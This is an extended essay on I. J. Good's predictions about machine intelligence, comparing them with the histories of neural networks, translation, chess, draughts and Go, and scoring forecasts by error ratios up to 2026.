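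A program, rather than a person, can supply the scores used in training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that it had trained, after the prediction stage, by reinforcement alone, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 16 to 71 per cent. Good had wondered in 1958 how a machine might reward itself for finding a better way to classify things. He concluded that it would need some measure of simplicity, which has proved harder to provide than a check on answers.

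Good overestimated how much reward could do by itself. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting text, where every word provides a correction, while a reward may be a single number for an answer thousands of words long. His chemical bath would also have treated all recently used neurons alike, whether or not they had helped. Reinforcement learning today relies on backpropagation to calculate a separate change for each connection.

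Good's plan for a hybrid machine was closer to what happened. A chatbot can pass a sum to a calculator or write a program and run it, which leaves the fully analysed steps to ordinary computing. But the network does much of the step-by-step reasoning that he assigned to the computer, and it is itself a program that runs on computers.

### Millions of units at once

In the monograph, Good thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of units working at the same time. He reasoned, though he was not certain, that the brain had too many neurons and synapses for even very fast components to match by working one at a time.

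Graphics processors, developed for video games, calculate the colours of many points on a screen at once. The same circuits suit neural networks, which need huge numbers of similar multiplications. The Toronto group trained its 2012 network on two of these processors. A single Nvidia chip of the kind used in xAI's Colossus does roughly 280,000 multiplications per clock cycle, so four of them do more than a million. By contrast, a processor that did ten billion operations a second, one after another, would have needed about a million years to train GPT-3. Good was right about parallel computation, though his units were artificial neurons and these are arithmetic circuits that each work for many neurons in turn.

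He also guessed that builders could use "money and complication" to make up for a lack of ingenuity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might become ultraintelligent through education, and a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion might do equally well. His numbers were arbitrary, but developers have since improved neural networks largely by making them bigger.

### Ordinary language and translation

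Good wrote in the monograph that the machine would have to handle ordinary language "with great facility", so that an instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also suspected that natural language, more than formal logic, was essential to scientific imagination. The leading AI systems of 2026 did grow out of language models.

In 1962 Good claimed, without giving a date, that people would be able to program a computer effectively in ordinary typed language "if and only if" nearly perfect machine translation became possible. He agreed with Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, that such translation would require a deep analysis of meaning, and he thought that programming in ordinary language depended on solving the same problems.

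In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding stopped. Fifty years later Google moved its translation service to neural networks, which cut errors by about 60 per cent on several pairs of languages. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all later language models, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a transformer, could write short programs from typed descriptions, though its first version solved only 29 per cent of a set of test problems at the first attempt. By 2026 programmers were routinely giving AI systems whole tasks in plain English.

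The two abilities arrived within a few years of each other and from the same technology, as Good's reasoning implied. Taken literally, "only if" is too strong, because people can program in English even though translation is still far from perfect for languages with little written text.

Neither ability required the analysis of meaning that Good expected in 1962, because the networks learned enough from examples. By the time he wrote the monograph, he had changed his mind, and he argued there that a neural network might in effect learn semantics through reward and punishment, as a child does, before anyone had solved all the problems of semantics.

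### Cell assemblies and meaning

The longest part of the monograph concerns how a brain or machine could hold a meaning. Good started from a theory the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. A cell assembly is a large group of neurons that keep one another active for perhaps half a second, and corresponds to a single element of conscious thought, such as a word. Neurons also have to inhibit one another, or the activity would spread through the whole cortex. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up and help determine which assembly comes next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

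He estimated the size of an assembly from a filing system for punched cards, in which each subject has its own random set of holes. Cards can hold the greatest variety of information when half the positions have holes. If a card combines m subjects, and each uses a fraction p of the positions, then

(1 − p)^m = 1/2

Good took m = 20 from the game of twenty questions, which makes p about a thirtieth. By coincidence, Kimi K2 also uses about a thirtieth of its trillion parameters for each word or part of a word. Moonshot designed it that way to reduce computation, whereas Good thought it a great waste to leave most of a machine idle.

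Neuroscientists still work with Hebb's idea. In 2012 a group at MIT made mice freeze in fear by using light to reactivate neurons that had been active when the mice learned to be afraid. But the theory did not guide the design of today's language models. A transformer stores numbers for every word of the text so far and uses them each time it produces another word, rather than holding a word in memory by letting a group of units reverberate.

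Good's account of learning was different too. He supposed that a synapse has only a few possible strengths and jumps between them at random, usually upwards when it is in use and downwards when it is not. The downward jumps would explain forgetting and prevent all the synapses from ending up at maximum strength. Backpropagation calculates each change instead of making it at random, though many developers also shrink all the strengths slightly at every step for a similar reason. Developers also do not use his tunable radio links.

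Two of his formal suggestions have aged better. He proposed to represent the meaning of a statement by its effect on what a person or machine would think next. For each possible next thought, he took the logarithm of a ratio: the thought's probability if the listener hears that the statement is true, divided by its probability if the listener hears that it is false. Nobody could measure this in a brain, but a researcher can easily calculate something similar for a language model, which gives a probability for every possible next word.

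Good's other suggestion was for libraries. He noted that people see a link between "ferry" and "fare" even if they have never come across the words together, because they know "bus" and "fare". To capture such links, a computer could use a table of how often each index term goes with each document to derive a list of numbers, or vector, for every term and document. Similar vectors would indicate a relevant document. Good warned that the amount of calculation would be "exceedingly great". Researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone laboratory, published a very similar method in 1990. Language models also represent words as vectors, but they learn them by predicting text.

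## Chess, draughts and Go

In January 1958, Good used chess as his main example to explain how an instructor might train a machine. He thought chess shared several features with theoretical research in science but was simple enough to discuss conveniently. Turing and the American engineer Claude Shannon had already written about chess programs. Games also make progress easy to measure, because the rules are exact, every game has a result, and a machine can play against people of known strength.

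Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote, in a history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever reached the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. A forecast about chess could therefore be wrong both about when a machine would become champion and about what else that machine would be able to do.

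### How a chess program chooses a move

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by working out every continuation to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting each player's separately. There are therefore around 30^80, or 10^118, lines of play, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Good said in the second part of his lecture, in *Computers and Automation*, that a complete catalogue of the possibilities would use up all the matter in the observable universe. His claim holds for lines of play, but many of them lead to the same positions. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, put the number of chess positions at about 10^44. A catalogue of positions that used one atom for each would weigh less than a ten-thousandth as much as the Moon.

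A program therefore looks only a few turns ahead and then estimates who is winning. Most of the estimate comes from counting pieces. Good gave the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9½ for a queen, and a program adds smaller amounts for advantages such as control of the centre. It then assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so each move is worth only the lowest score the opponent can force. Suppose White has three moves to consider and Black has three replies to each:

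| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8.5 | +1.2 | −8.5 |
| Knight to the centre | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Pawn forward | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

A program that considered only its own move would take the pawn and lose its queen. Looking one turn further, it moves the knight.

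The program can also skip some positions. Once it has found that the knight move guarantees +0.2, it can reject the pawn move after examining a single reply, because that reply lowers the score to −0.3 and Black would never choose one better for White. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. With 30 moves in each position, looking six turns ahead means scoring 729 million final positions. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning reduces that to about 54,000.

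The program also needs a rule for when to stop searching. If it stops right after the queen takes the pawn, it counts the pawn and misses the recapture. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, credits Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and world champion of correspondence chess, with the first rigorous treatment of this "horizon effect". Good had already described the usual remedy in 1958. His machine would follow captures and other nearly forced moves until the position became quiet, and only then score it. If it was short of time, it would follow fewer of these moves.

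Good also wanted to turn the score into odds of winning. In master games, White won about 1.4 times as often as Black, and Good judged that the advantage of moving first was worth a fifth of a pawn. If every fifth of a pawn multiplies the odds by 1.4, a whole pawn multiplies them by 1.4⁵, or about 5, and a queen by about five million. The logarithm of the odds is then a sum of the advantages on the board. Chess websites now use a similar formula to convert a computer's score into a player's chance of winning.

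### The forecasts

The boldest forecast came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were writing a chess program. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed an address that Simon gave to a society of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music of real aesthetic value. He said that one computer at the time played "a pretty fair game of checkers" (draughts) and that several others knew "the rudiments of chess".

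Some listeners who knew chess well found the forecast absurd. One player, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read the articles on Simon and Newell's program and laughed "because I knew too much about chess".

Good, also a strong player, gave his lecture two months after Simon's. In the first part, printed in Computers and Automation (1959), he called it "an open question" whether anyone would build a really good chess machine within twenty years. He knew of a program at Manchester that solved problems where White must force mate in two moves, but he said it barely touched the fringe of the subject.

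In December 1959 Wiener told a meeting in Chicago that some friends who worked on game-playing programs expected machines to play master chess in 10 to 25 years. He was no chess expert and gave no date of his own, but he explained why chess was harder for a machine than draughts. The draughts programs used the same weights throughout the game, which made them clumsy once few pieces remained. In chess the opening also differs from later play, because the pieces start out hemmed in and players have to bring them into action. Wiener suggested that a program could learn separate weights for each stage. He was generous in crediting the chess programs of 1959 with a fair amateur game. The best-known one, by Alex Bernstein at IBM, considered only seven moves in each position, took about eight minutes per move, and lost to any competent player.

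Good's 1965 monograph raised the possibility that a machine might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap. In *The Mystery of Go*, published in New Scientist in January of that year, Good (1965) wrote that it would be even harder to program a computer to play a reasonable game of Go than of chess. "A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess", printed in 1968, was a research programme, not a forecast. It recommended looking further ahead in unsettled positions, which Good called turbulent, than in quiet ones. Five years later the best chess programs were still well short of master strength.

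| Date | Who | Forecast | Date named |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | November 1967 |
| January 1958 | Good | A really good chess machine is "an open question" | January 1978 |
| December 1959 | Wiener's friends | Machines will play master chess | 1969 to 1984 |
| January 1965 | Good | Go will be harder to program than chess | none |
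| 1965 | Good | A stored opening trap may beat a grandmaster | none |
| 1965 | Richard Bellman, mathematician | Draughts will be "a completely decidable game" | 1975 |
| August 1968 | David Levy, chess master | No program will beat him in a match | August 1978 |

### Samuel's draughts program

Draughts seemed to be the first game that computers had mastered, because Samuel's program had learned to beat him. Samuel (1959) wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that it needed 8 or 10 hours of playing time to do so. The program started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of features that might matter, and had to learn how much each feature counted and whether it was good or bad.

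The program learned in two ways. One was to store positions it had already analysed, with their scores. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could use its score. Because that score came from an earlier search, the program could in effect look further ahead. This method improved its play slowly but continually.

The second method adjusted the weights. The program scored the current position directly, then scored it again by looking several turns ahead. If the direct score was +2 and looking ahead gave −1, the program had given too much weight to some of the features present. It kept a running record of which features tended to occur when the direct score was too high or too low, and changed their weights accordingly. Samuel gave the program a sense of direction by fixing the value of being ahead in pieces, which kept it from drifting to a scoring system that rated all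 positions equal.

Samuel also had the program play against itself. One copy changed its weights as it played, while the other kept its weights fixed. If the learning copy won, the other copy adopted the new weights. If the learning copy lost too often, the program made a large arbitrary change to get it unstuck.

Good predicted in his lecture that general-purpose computers would "quite soon" find their own weights for scoring quiet positions, which he called making probability judgments in a rather thin sense. Samuel published eighteen months later, but he had been running his program for some years, so what Good predicted already existed in a slightly different form.

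In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealy, whom the press described as a master. Schaeffer and Lake later found that Nealy had never got beyond the class below master and had lost through a trivial mistake. Nealy won a match against the program a year later without losing a game. In 1965 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contenders for the world championship, and lost all eight. Yet in 1979 a popular book on the brain still called an improved version "virtually unbeatable". Many researchers thought there was little left to do on draughts and moved to chess.

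Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that his program was much stronger but still unable to outplay masters. He was harsher in an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). Learning by adjusting weights had soon reached a plateau. A more elaborate scheme looked promising until quite ordinary players found its weaknesses and steered the program into positions that it played very badly. Samuel concluded that the program's improvement had been "more a triumph of brute speed" than evidence of a good method. He now thought the program lacked any explanation from experts of how they made their decisions.

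### Chess from 1967 to 1997

Chess federations rate players on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should score on average

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. A lead of 200 points is worth about three points in every four games.

In January 1967, Mac Hack, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, became the first program to enter a chess tournament for people. It drew one game and lost four. By November, when Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast expired, it was rated at no more than about 1,500, while the world champion, Tigran Petrosian, was rated at about 2,650. A gap that size gives the program an expected score of one point in every 750 games.

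Levy, the Scottish champion, made his bet in August 1968, after a conversation with two leading AI researchers, John McCarthy of Stanford and Donald Michie of Edinburgh. Each staked £250 that a program would beat Levy in a match within ten years. Others joined later, and the total reached £1,250. In the deciding match, which began in August 1978, Levy played Chess 4.7, from Northwestern University, and beat it 3½–1½. He did not lose a match to a computer until December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

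| Year | Program | Approximate rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,500 | First program in a human tournament |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,050 | Lost to Levy |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 | First program to earn the US title of master |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 | Beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 2,800 | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov |

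These ratings rose fairly steadily. Between 1967 and 1978, programs gained about 50 points a year, and in 1978 the best one was 675 points behind the world champion, Anatoly Karpov. At that rate, a computer would have drawn level in early 1992. It took until 1997, so this extrapolation had an error ratio of 1.4, far better than the forecast by Simon and Newell, who had expert knowledge but no ratings.

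Much of the rise in playing strength came from greater speed. Belle examined up to 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, or 1,250 times as many. Even with good pruning, looking one turn further ahead takes roughly six times the work, so the added speed allowed a search about four turns deeper. The deeper search came with a gain of some 550 rating points, though better scoring of positions also helped.

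Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. With the score level before the last game, he chose a defence that allows White to sacrifice a knight. Deep Blue had the sacrifice stored in its opening book, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Good's remark about an opening trap thus came true against the strongest grandmaster. Six games is a small sample, and Kasparov played the last one badly. But in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and the best programs are now rated several hundred points above any person.

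### Solving draughts

The draughts champion Marion Tinsley held out against computers almost as long as Kasparov did in chess. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on the program Chinook in 1989. In 1990 it came second to Tinsley at the US Open, which earned it the right to play for the world title. The governing bodies refused, arguing that the championship was for people. They created a separate title for matches between people and machines only after Tinsley had resigned the human one in protest. Simon and Newell had foreseen that the rules might bar a computer from competing in chess.

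Tinsley beat Chinook by four games to two, with 33 draws, in their 1992 match in London. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of ill health after six draws, and Chinook took the title. Tinsley died the next year. By 1996, Chinook had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players.

Chinook owed little to Samuel's methods. It usually looked at least 19 turns ahead, and its programmers set the weights of its 25 features after long discussions with an expert player. That was close to what Samuel had recommended in 1980. The weights differed between four phases of the game, as Wiener had proposed. Chinook also had a library of 60,000 opening positions and a table of the correct result for every position with eight or fewer pieces.

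Programmers build such a table backwards, starting with positions where the player to move has no pieces or no legal move and has therefore lost. A position is a win if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The computer repeats these steps until it can label no more positions, and the rest are draws. Good noted in 1958 that some chess endings could be completely worked out, and programmers have since done this for every ending with up to seven pieces.

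The table also made it possible to solve the whole game. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which would take 16 million years to check at a million a second. But to prove that a player can win from a position, a program needs to find only one winning move for that player and check it against every reply. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root. Schaeffer's group searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached the table, which by then covered every position with ten pieces or fewer. Dozens of computers worked on the problem almost continuously from 1989. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

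Bellman had thought it "safe to predict" in 1965 that this would take ten years. It took 42.

### Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Good wrote in New Scientist that a strong player often cannot convincingly tell a beginner why one move is better than another. A move may be good because it looks influential, or bad because it is too timid. Hardly anyone had managed to turn such judgments into numbers.

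One of his diagrams shows why counting stones does not help. In a "ladder", one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every turn. A single distant stone in the path of the chase reverses the outcome. All stones are alike, so none has a fixed value like the chess queen's 9½ points, and the value of each depends on the whole board. Go's game tree is also much wider. A typical position has about 250 moves, so looking four turns ahead produces about 4 billion positions, compared with fewer than a million in chess.

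Good also estimated how much skill Go allows. Go players had about thirty grades, and a player's odds of beating someone one grade lower were about 2 to 1. On Elo's scale, each step is worth 120 points, so the whole range covers about 3,500. A chess player 3,500 points below the world champion would be below the lowest rating the US federation gives.

He saw two ways to write a Go program: "formalise the principles of good strategy", or design a program that learns. Programmers tried the first way for nearly forty years. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* names Albert Zobrist's 1968 program as probably the first. In 1998, a year after Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist Martin Müller gave one of the best programs a 29-stone handicap and still won. Progress sped up in 2006, when programs began to score a position by playing thousands of partly random games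 from it and counting the wins.

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, DeepMind trained them on 30 million moves from human games, until the program could predict a player's move 57 per cent of the time. One network suggested moves worth examining, so the search considered fewer options at each turn, and another estimated who would win, so the search didn't have to look as many moves ahead. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

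Good had recommended this order of training for his chess machine in 1958. The instructor would first tell the machine which judgments were right. Later, it would have to learn from its own successes and failures to develop "a mind of its own", because otherwise people would always insist that their judgments were better.

Good was right that Go would be harder than chess for computers. They beat the best Go players 19 years after they beat the best chess player. The gap was wider for a "reasonable game", since chess programs reached the level of an ordinary club player around 1970 and Go programs did so only in the late 2000s. Good was also right about the reason, and one of the two methods he suggested was the one that worked. He gave no date, so his forecast has no error ratio.

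### How large the errors were

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: world chess champion | 10 | 39.5 | 3.9 |
| Bellman: draughts solved | 10 | 42 | 4.2 |
| McCarthy and Michie: a program beats Levy | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Wiener's friends: master chess | 10 to 25 | 24 | 1.4 from the middle of the range |
| Good: a really good chess machine | 20, as an open question | 26 to 31 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

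Good's ratio depends on what "really good" means. It is 1.3 if a US master's title is enough and 1.5 if the machine has to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. The ratio is also a little unfair to Good, because he did not predict that a machine would reach that level. By January 1978, programs could beat most club players but not a master such as Levy, so the answer to his open question was no, though the programs were not far short. Wiener's friends were also right, but the result came near the far end of their range, which was wide enough to make being right fairly easy.

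Simon never accepted that his forecasts had failed. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked for a reference in 1998, Simon replied that they had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. The emails are in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). A computer did beat the world champion, which many people had said would never happen. But Simon had forecast it within ten years, and it took four times as long. The programs of 1957 could barely play, so their record gave no support for such a short period.

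### Strong play and general intelligence

The second error was about what it means for a machine to play chess well. Simon and Newell designed their program to choose moves as people do, by pursuing goals and considering only a few promising lines. Programs improved most when programmers gave this up. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their program to examine every legal move, and its successors dominated computer chess for the rest of the decade. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an engineer, spent some twenty years on a program that was supposed to think like a master, but it never played at a serious level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining 200 million positions a second, while a person considers a few at most. It used thousands of hand-made rules to score positions and could do nothing except play chess.

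Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought there had always been signs that skill at chess doesn't imply general intelligence, because some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess. This is a fair point, though easier to make in hindsight. Strong play in people also takes memory, concentration and years of study, so it is some evidence of a person's other abilities. The mistake was to assume that it would be the same evidence of ability in a machine that chose its moves in a different way.

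General language models, by contrast, have done well at mathematics but poorly at chess. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The next month, eight general models played in an online chess tournament. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, estimated its rating at around 1,200, below Mac Hack's. Another model was eliminated in the first round because it kept trying to make illegal moves. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 models played better, but they were still far weaker than a free chess program on a phone. A general model can, however, use such a program or write one.

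Good had been more careful than most about what chess would prove. He thought a machine could play well just by finding good weights for features that people had listed, but that it would be far more impressive if it formed new abstractions, such as the idea of doubled pawns (two pawns of the same colour on one file). A machine that was any good at that would be "well on the way to becoming a first-class scientist". This was too optimistic. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that had never seen a human game, could form abstractions about board games but was no closer to being a scientist. Researchers who examined its network found that it represented many of the concepts that chess players use. Another group extracted ideas from it that were new to people and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

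### Learning from self-play

The researchers who studied games still have a good defence. Samuel wrote in 1959 that the principles of learning he had tested were "of course, applicable to many other situations". If he was right, games did lead towards general methods, and the mistake was to look for those methods in the finished program rather than in how it learned.

The evidence for this grew slowly. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon by having it play against itself. The network adjusted its estimate of each position to match its estimate a turn later, much as Samuel's program had compared its scores, and it came close to the level of the best human players. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same method and no human games. Its network suggests moves and predicts the result.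 A search that looks ahead from those suggestions finds better moves, and training adjusts the network to match the search and the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the leading chess program. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second as Stockfish.

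The method also worked outside games. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof used a version of it to write mathematical proofs, with a proof-checking program replacing the rules of chess. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at that year's mathematical Olympiad. Developers now train general language models in a similar way. These results strongly support Samuel's claim, although his own program never beat a master.

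Samuel's doubts of 1980 were partly wrong. He thought that the program needed human explanations, and Chinook's success with expert advice seemed to confirm this, but AlphaZero did better without any. His other complaint has held up better, because a program that plays only against itself learns little about positions it never tries. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, which had learned mostly from self-play and was far stronger than human champions. He used a method, found by another program, that led KataGo into a mistake about encircled groups. Samuel's program had failed in the same way when ordinary players discovered what it overlooked.

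Self-play also requires a way to judge results quickly, with little computation and without error. In their 1957 address, Simon and Newell distinguished problems with an exact goal from "ill-structured" ones with a vague goal, such as an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. They expected computers to handle both kinds soon and offered chess as a sign of progress, but chess has one of the most exact goals of any human activity. The language models that can now draft an adequate sick-leave policy learned to do so mainly from text that people had written and from people's opinions of the results.

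## When the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive

Forecasts of an artificial brain are harder to check than forecasts about games, because there is no agreed test for one. Good also forecast two different things. In 1958 he gave a date for a "really useful" artificial brain, which could still fall well short of a clever person. He later gave one for an ultraintelligent machine, which has to far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. On most readings, the useful brain has arrived and the ultraintelligent machine has not.

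### Twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half

Good first gave a date in the IBM lecture of December 1958, because he thought nobody could decide how much to spend on artificial brains without guessing the odds of success. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build a useful one within a century, and guessed that, if so, it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a date of December 1978, with a range from the spring of 1972 to the end of 1988.

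He did not explain where the twenty years came from. He weighed the huge number of neurons against the speed of electronics, and the long history of evolution against its wastefulness. He also considered the argument that chemists might find it easier to make life than engineers would to make a brain, and replied that people can examine their own conscious thoughts, which is no help in biochemistry. He was right about the order, since chatbots became popular before anyone had made a living cell from simple chemicals. But these points bear only on whether the task is feasible, and none of them is a reason to expect success in twenty years rather than forty.

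Suppose the really useful brain dates from 2026. The wait was then 68 years, or 3.4 times the central guess. Twenty years times 1½ is 30, a second factor of 1½ makes 45, and a third makes 67.5, so Good was out by about three of his factors, two more than he had allowed for. ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass public, came out in November 2022, which lowers the ratio only slightly. A looser reading of "really useful" lowers it much more:

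| What counts as really useful | Date | Years after the lecture | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that configures orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation | 1980 | 21 | 1.1 |
| Neural networks that read bank cheques | 1996 | 38 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 64 | 3.2 |
| The AI systems of 2026 | 2026 | 68 | 3.4 |

The program at Digital Equipment saved the company a lot of money and arrived almost exactly when Good had predicted. But it followed rules that people had written for a single job, and few would call it a brain. Good also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near what he called the critical size, so he almost certainly didn't mean a narrow program. ChatGPT, released in 2022, could draft letters, explain physics and write short programs, so 2022 is the fairest date for the first useful brain. Anyone who thinks a useful brain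 must do original science would choose 2026.

Good did not say how confident he was in his range. Assuming his errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a wait of 64 years or more had about a one in 40 chance if he was 50% sure of the range, and about a one in 360 chance if he was two-thirds sure.

Good's remark about the century makes his forecast stranger. "Odds on" might mean 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent for a wait of more than 100 years or for the machine never arriving. On the more generous reading of his range, only 1 to 2 per cent remains for a wait of 64 to 100 years, and the actual wait fell between those two figures. Good may have thought that the approach would either work soon or run into some basic obstacle.

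### Good's later dates

In the 1962 essay, Good guessed that "all this" would come to pass in 1978. He had given the same year before, but he now expected far more by then: a machine at least as able as Newton would have designed a better one, and science would be developing explosively. Even if AI's results in mathematics in 2026 count as the start of that development, it took 64 years to begin instead of 16, an error ratio of 4.0.

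Good also described the machines people might have to settle for if machine intelligence had a ceiling. They would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs a vast memory and only a little intelligence. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the AI systems of 2022 and 2023 well, but Good gave no date for such machines, and AI systems have since gone further.

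Good was more cautious in the monograph, where he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He added that a good deal of ambitious discussion and small-scale building would have to come before anyone could start to design one. Since "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent, this failed forecast counts less against him than his forecast for 1978.

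Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, divided computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. According to Muehlhauser, he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. In the eight years since his 1962 essay, his central date had therefore moved 16 years later. Yet relative to the time remaining, the new range was about as narrow as the earlier factor of 1½, even though his estimate had shifted so much.

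| Forecast made | Forecast | Years allowed | Error ratio by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years | 20 | 3.2 |
| 1962 | Explosive development of science in 1978 | 16 | at least 4.0 |
| April 1963 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by the end of 2000 | 38 | at least 1.7 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994 | 24 | at least 2.3 |

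The last two ratios are minimums because no machine yet fits Good's definition. AI comes closest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

AI is less far ahead at forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time that September. Another AI came second, and people took third and fourth place. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could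 easily be chance, and four of them individually beat every bot. Good required an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass the best people in everything, and at forecasting AI has only drawn level with them. This may not last, since the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

### Turing, Licklider, Simon and Minsky

Turing's 1950 forecast has the clearest test. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. In early 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, published an experiment in which judges exchanged typed messages with a person and a program for five minutes. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to act as a particular kind of person, the judges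 took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time. The forecast took about 75 years to come true, 1.5 times as long as Turing predicted.

Turing gave a much later date soon afterwards, in a BBC radio discussion with Newman, a brain surgeon and a philosopher (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*). Newman expected it to be a long time before a machine stood any chance in a test with no questions barred, and Turing agreed that it would take at least a hundred years. If the 2025 experiment counts as such a test, Turing was too pessimistic, and the ratio is at most 0.7. But Newman probably had in mind a harder test than five minutes of conversation, and people who know the weaknesses of chatbots can still devise questions that expose them. Turing's second date was for a stricter test than his first,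 so he had probably not changed his mind in the two years between them.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 about close cooperation between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500". His range ran from 1975 to 2465, which is almost certain to include the right date but too wide to help a planner much. If the chatbots of the early 2020s were the first machines to meet the study group's description, its 1980 date has an error ratio of about 3.1. Licklider's main point about cooperation has held up better, since for the next sixty years most of what computers contributed to thinking came from people working with them.

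Simon's best-known forecast, also from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because he went on to list jobs that people would keep, such as handling rough objects, operating earth-moving machines and dealing with customers face to face. This defence is only partly convincing, because Simon was applying comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the jobs where machines have the smallest lead, even if machines could do every job better. So the list does not limit his claim about what machines would be able to do. That claim has an error ratio of at least 3.3, since no machine in 2026 can do all the work of a plumber or a nurse. His economic forecast was much better, as people still do most of the jobs on his list.

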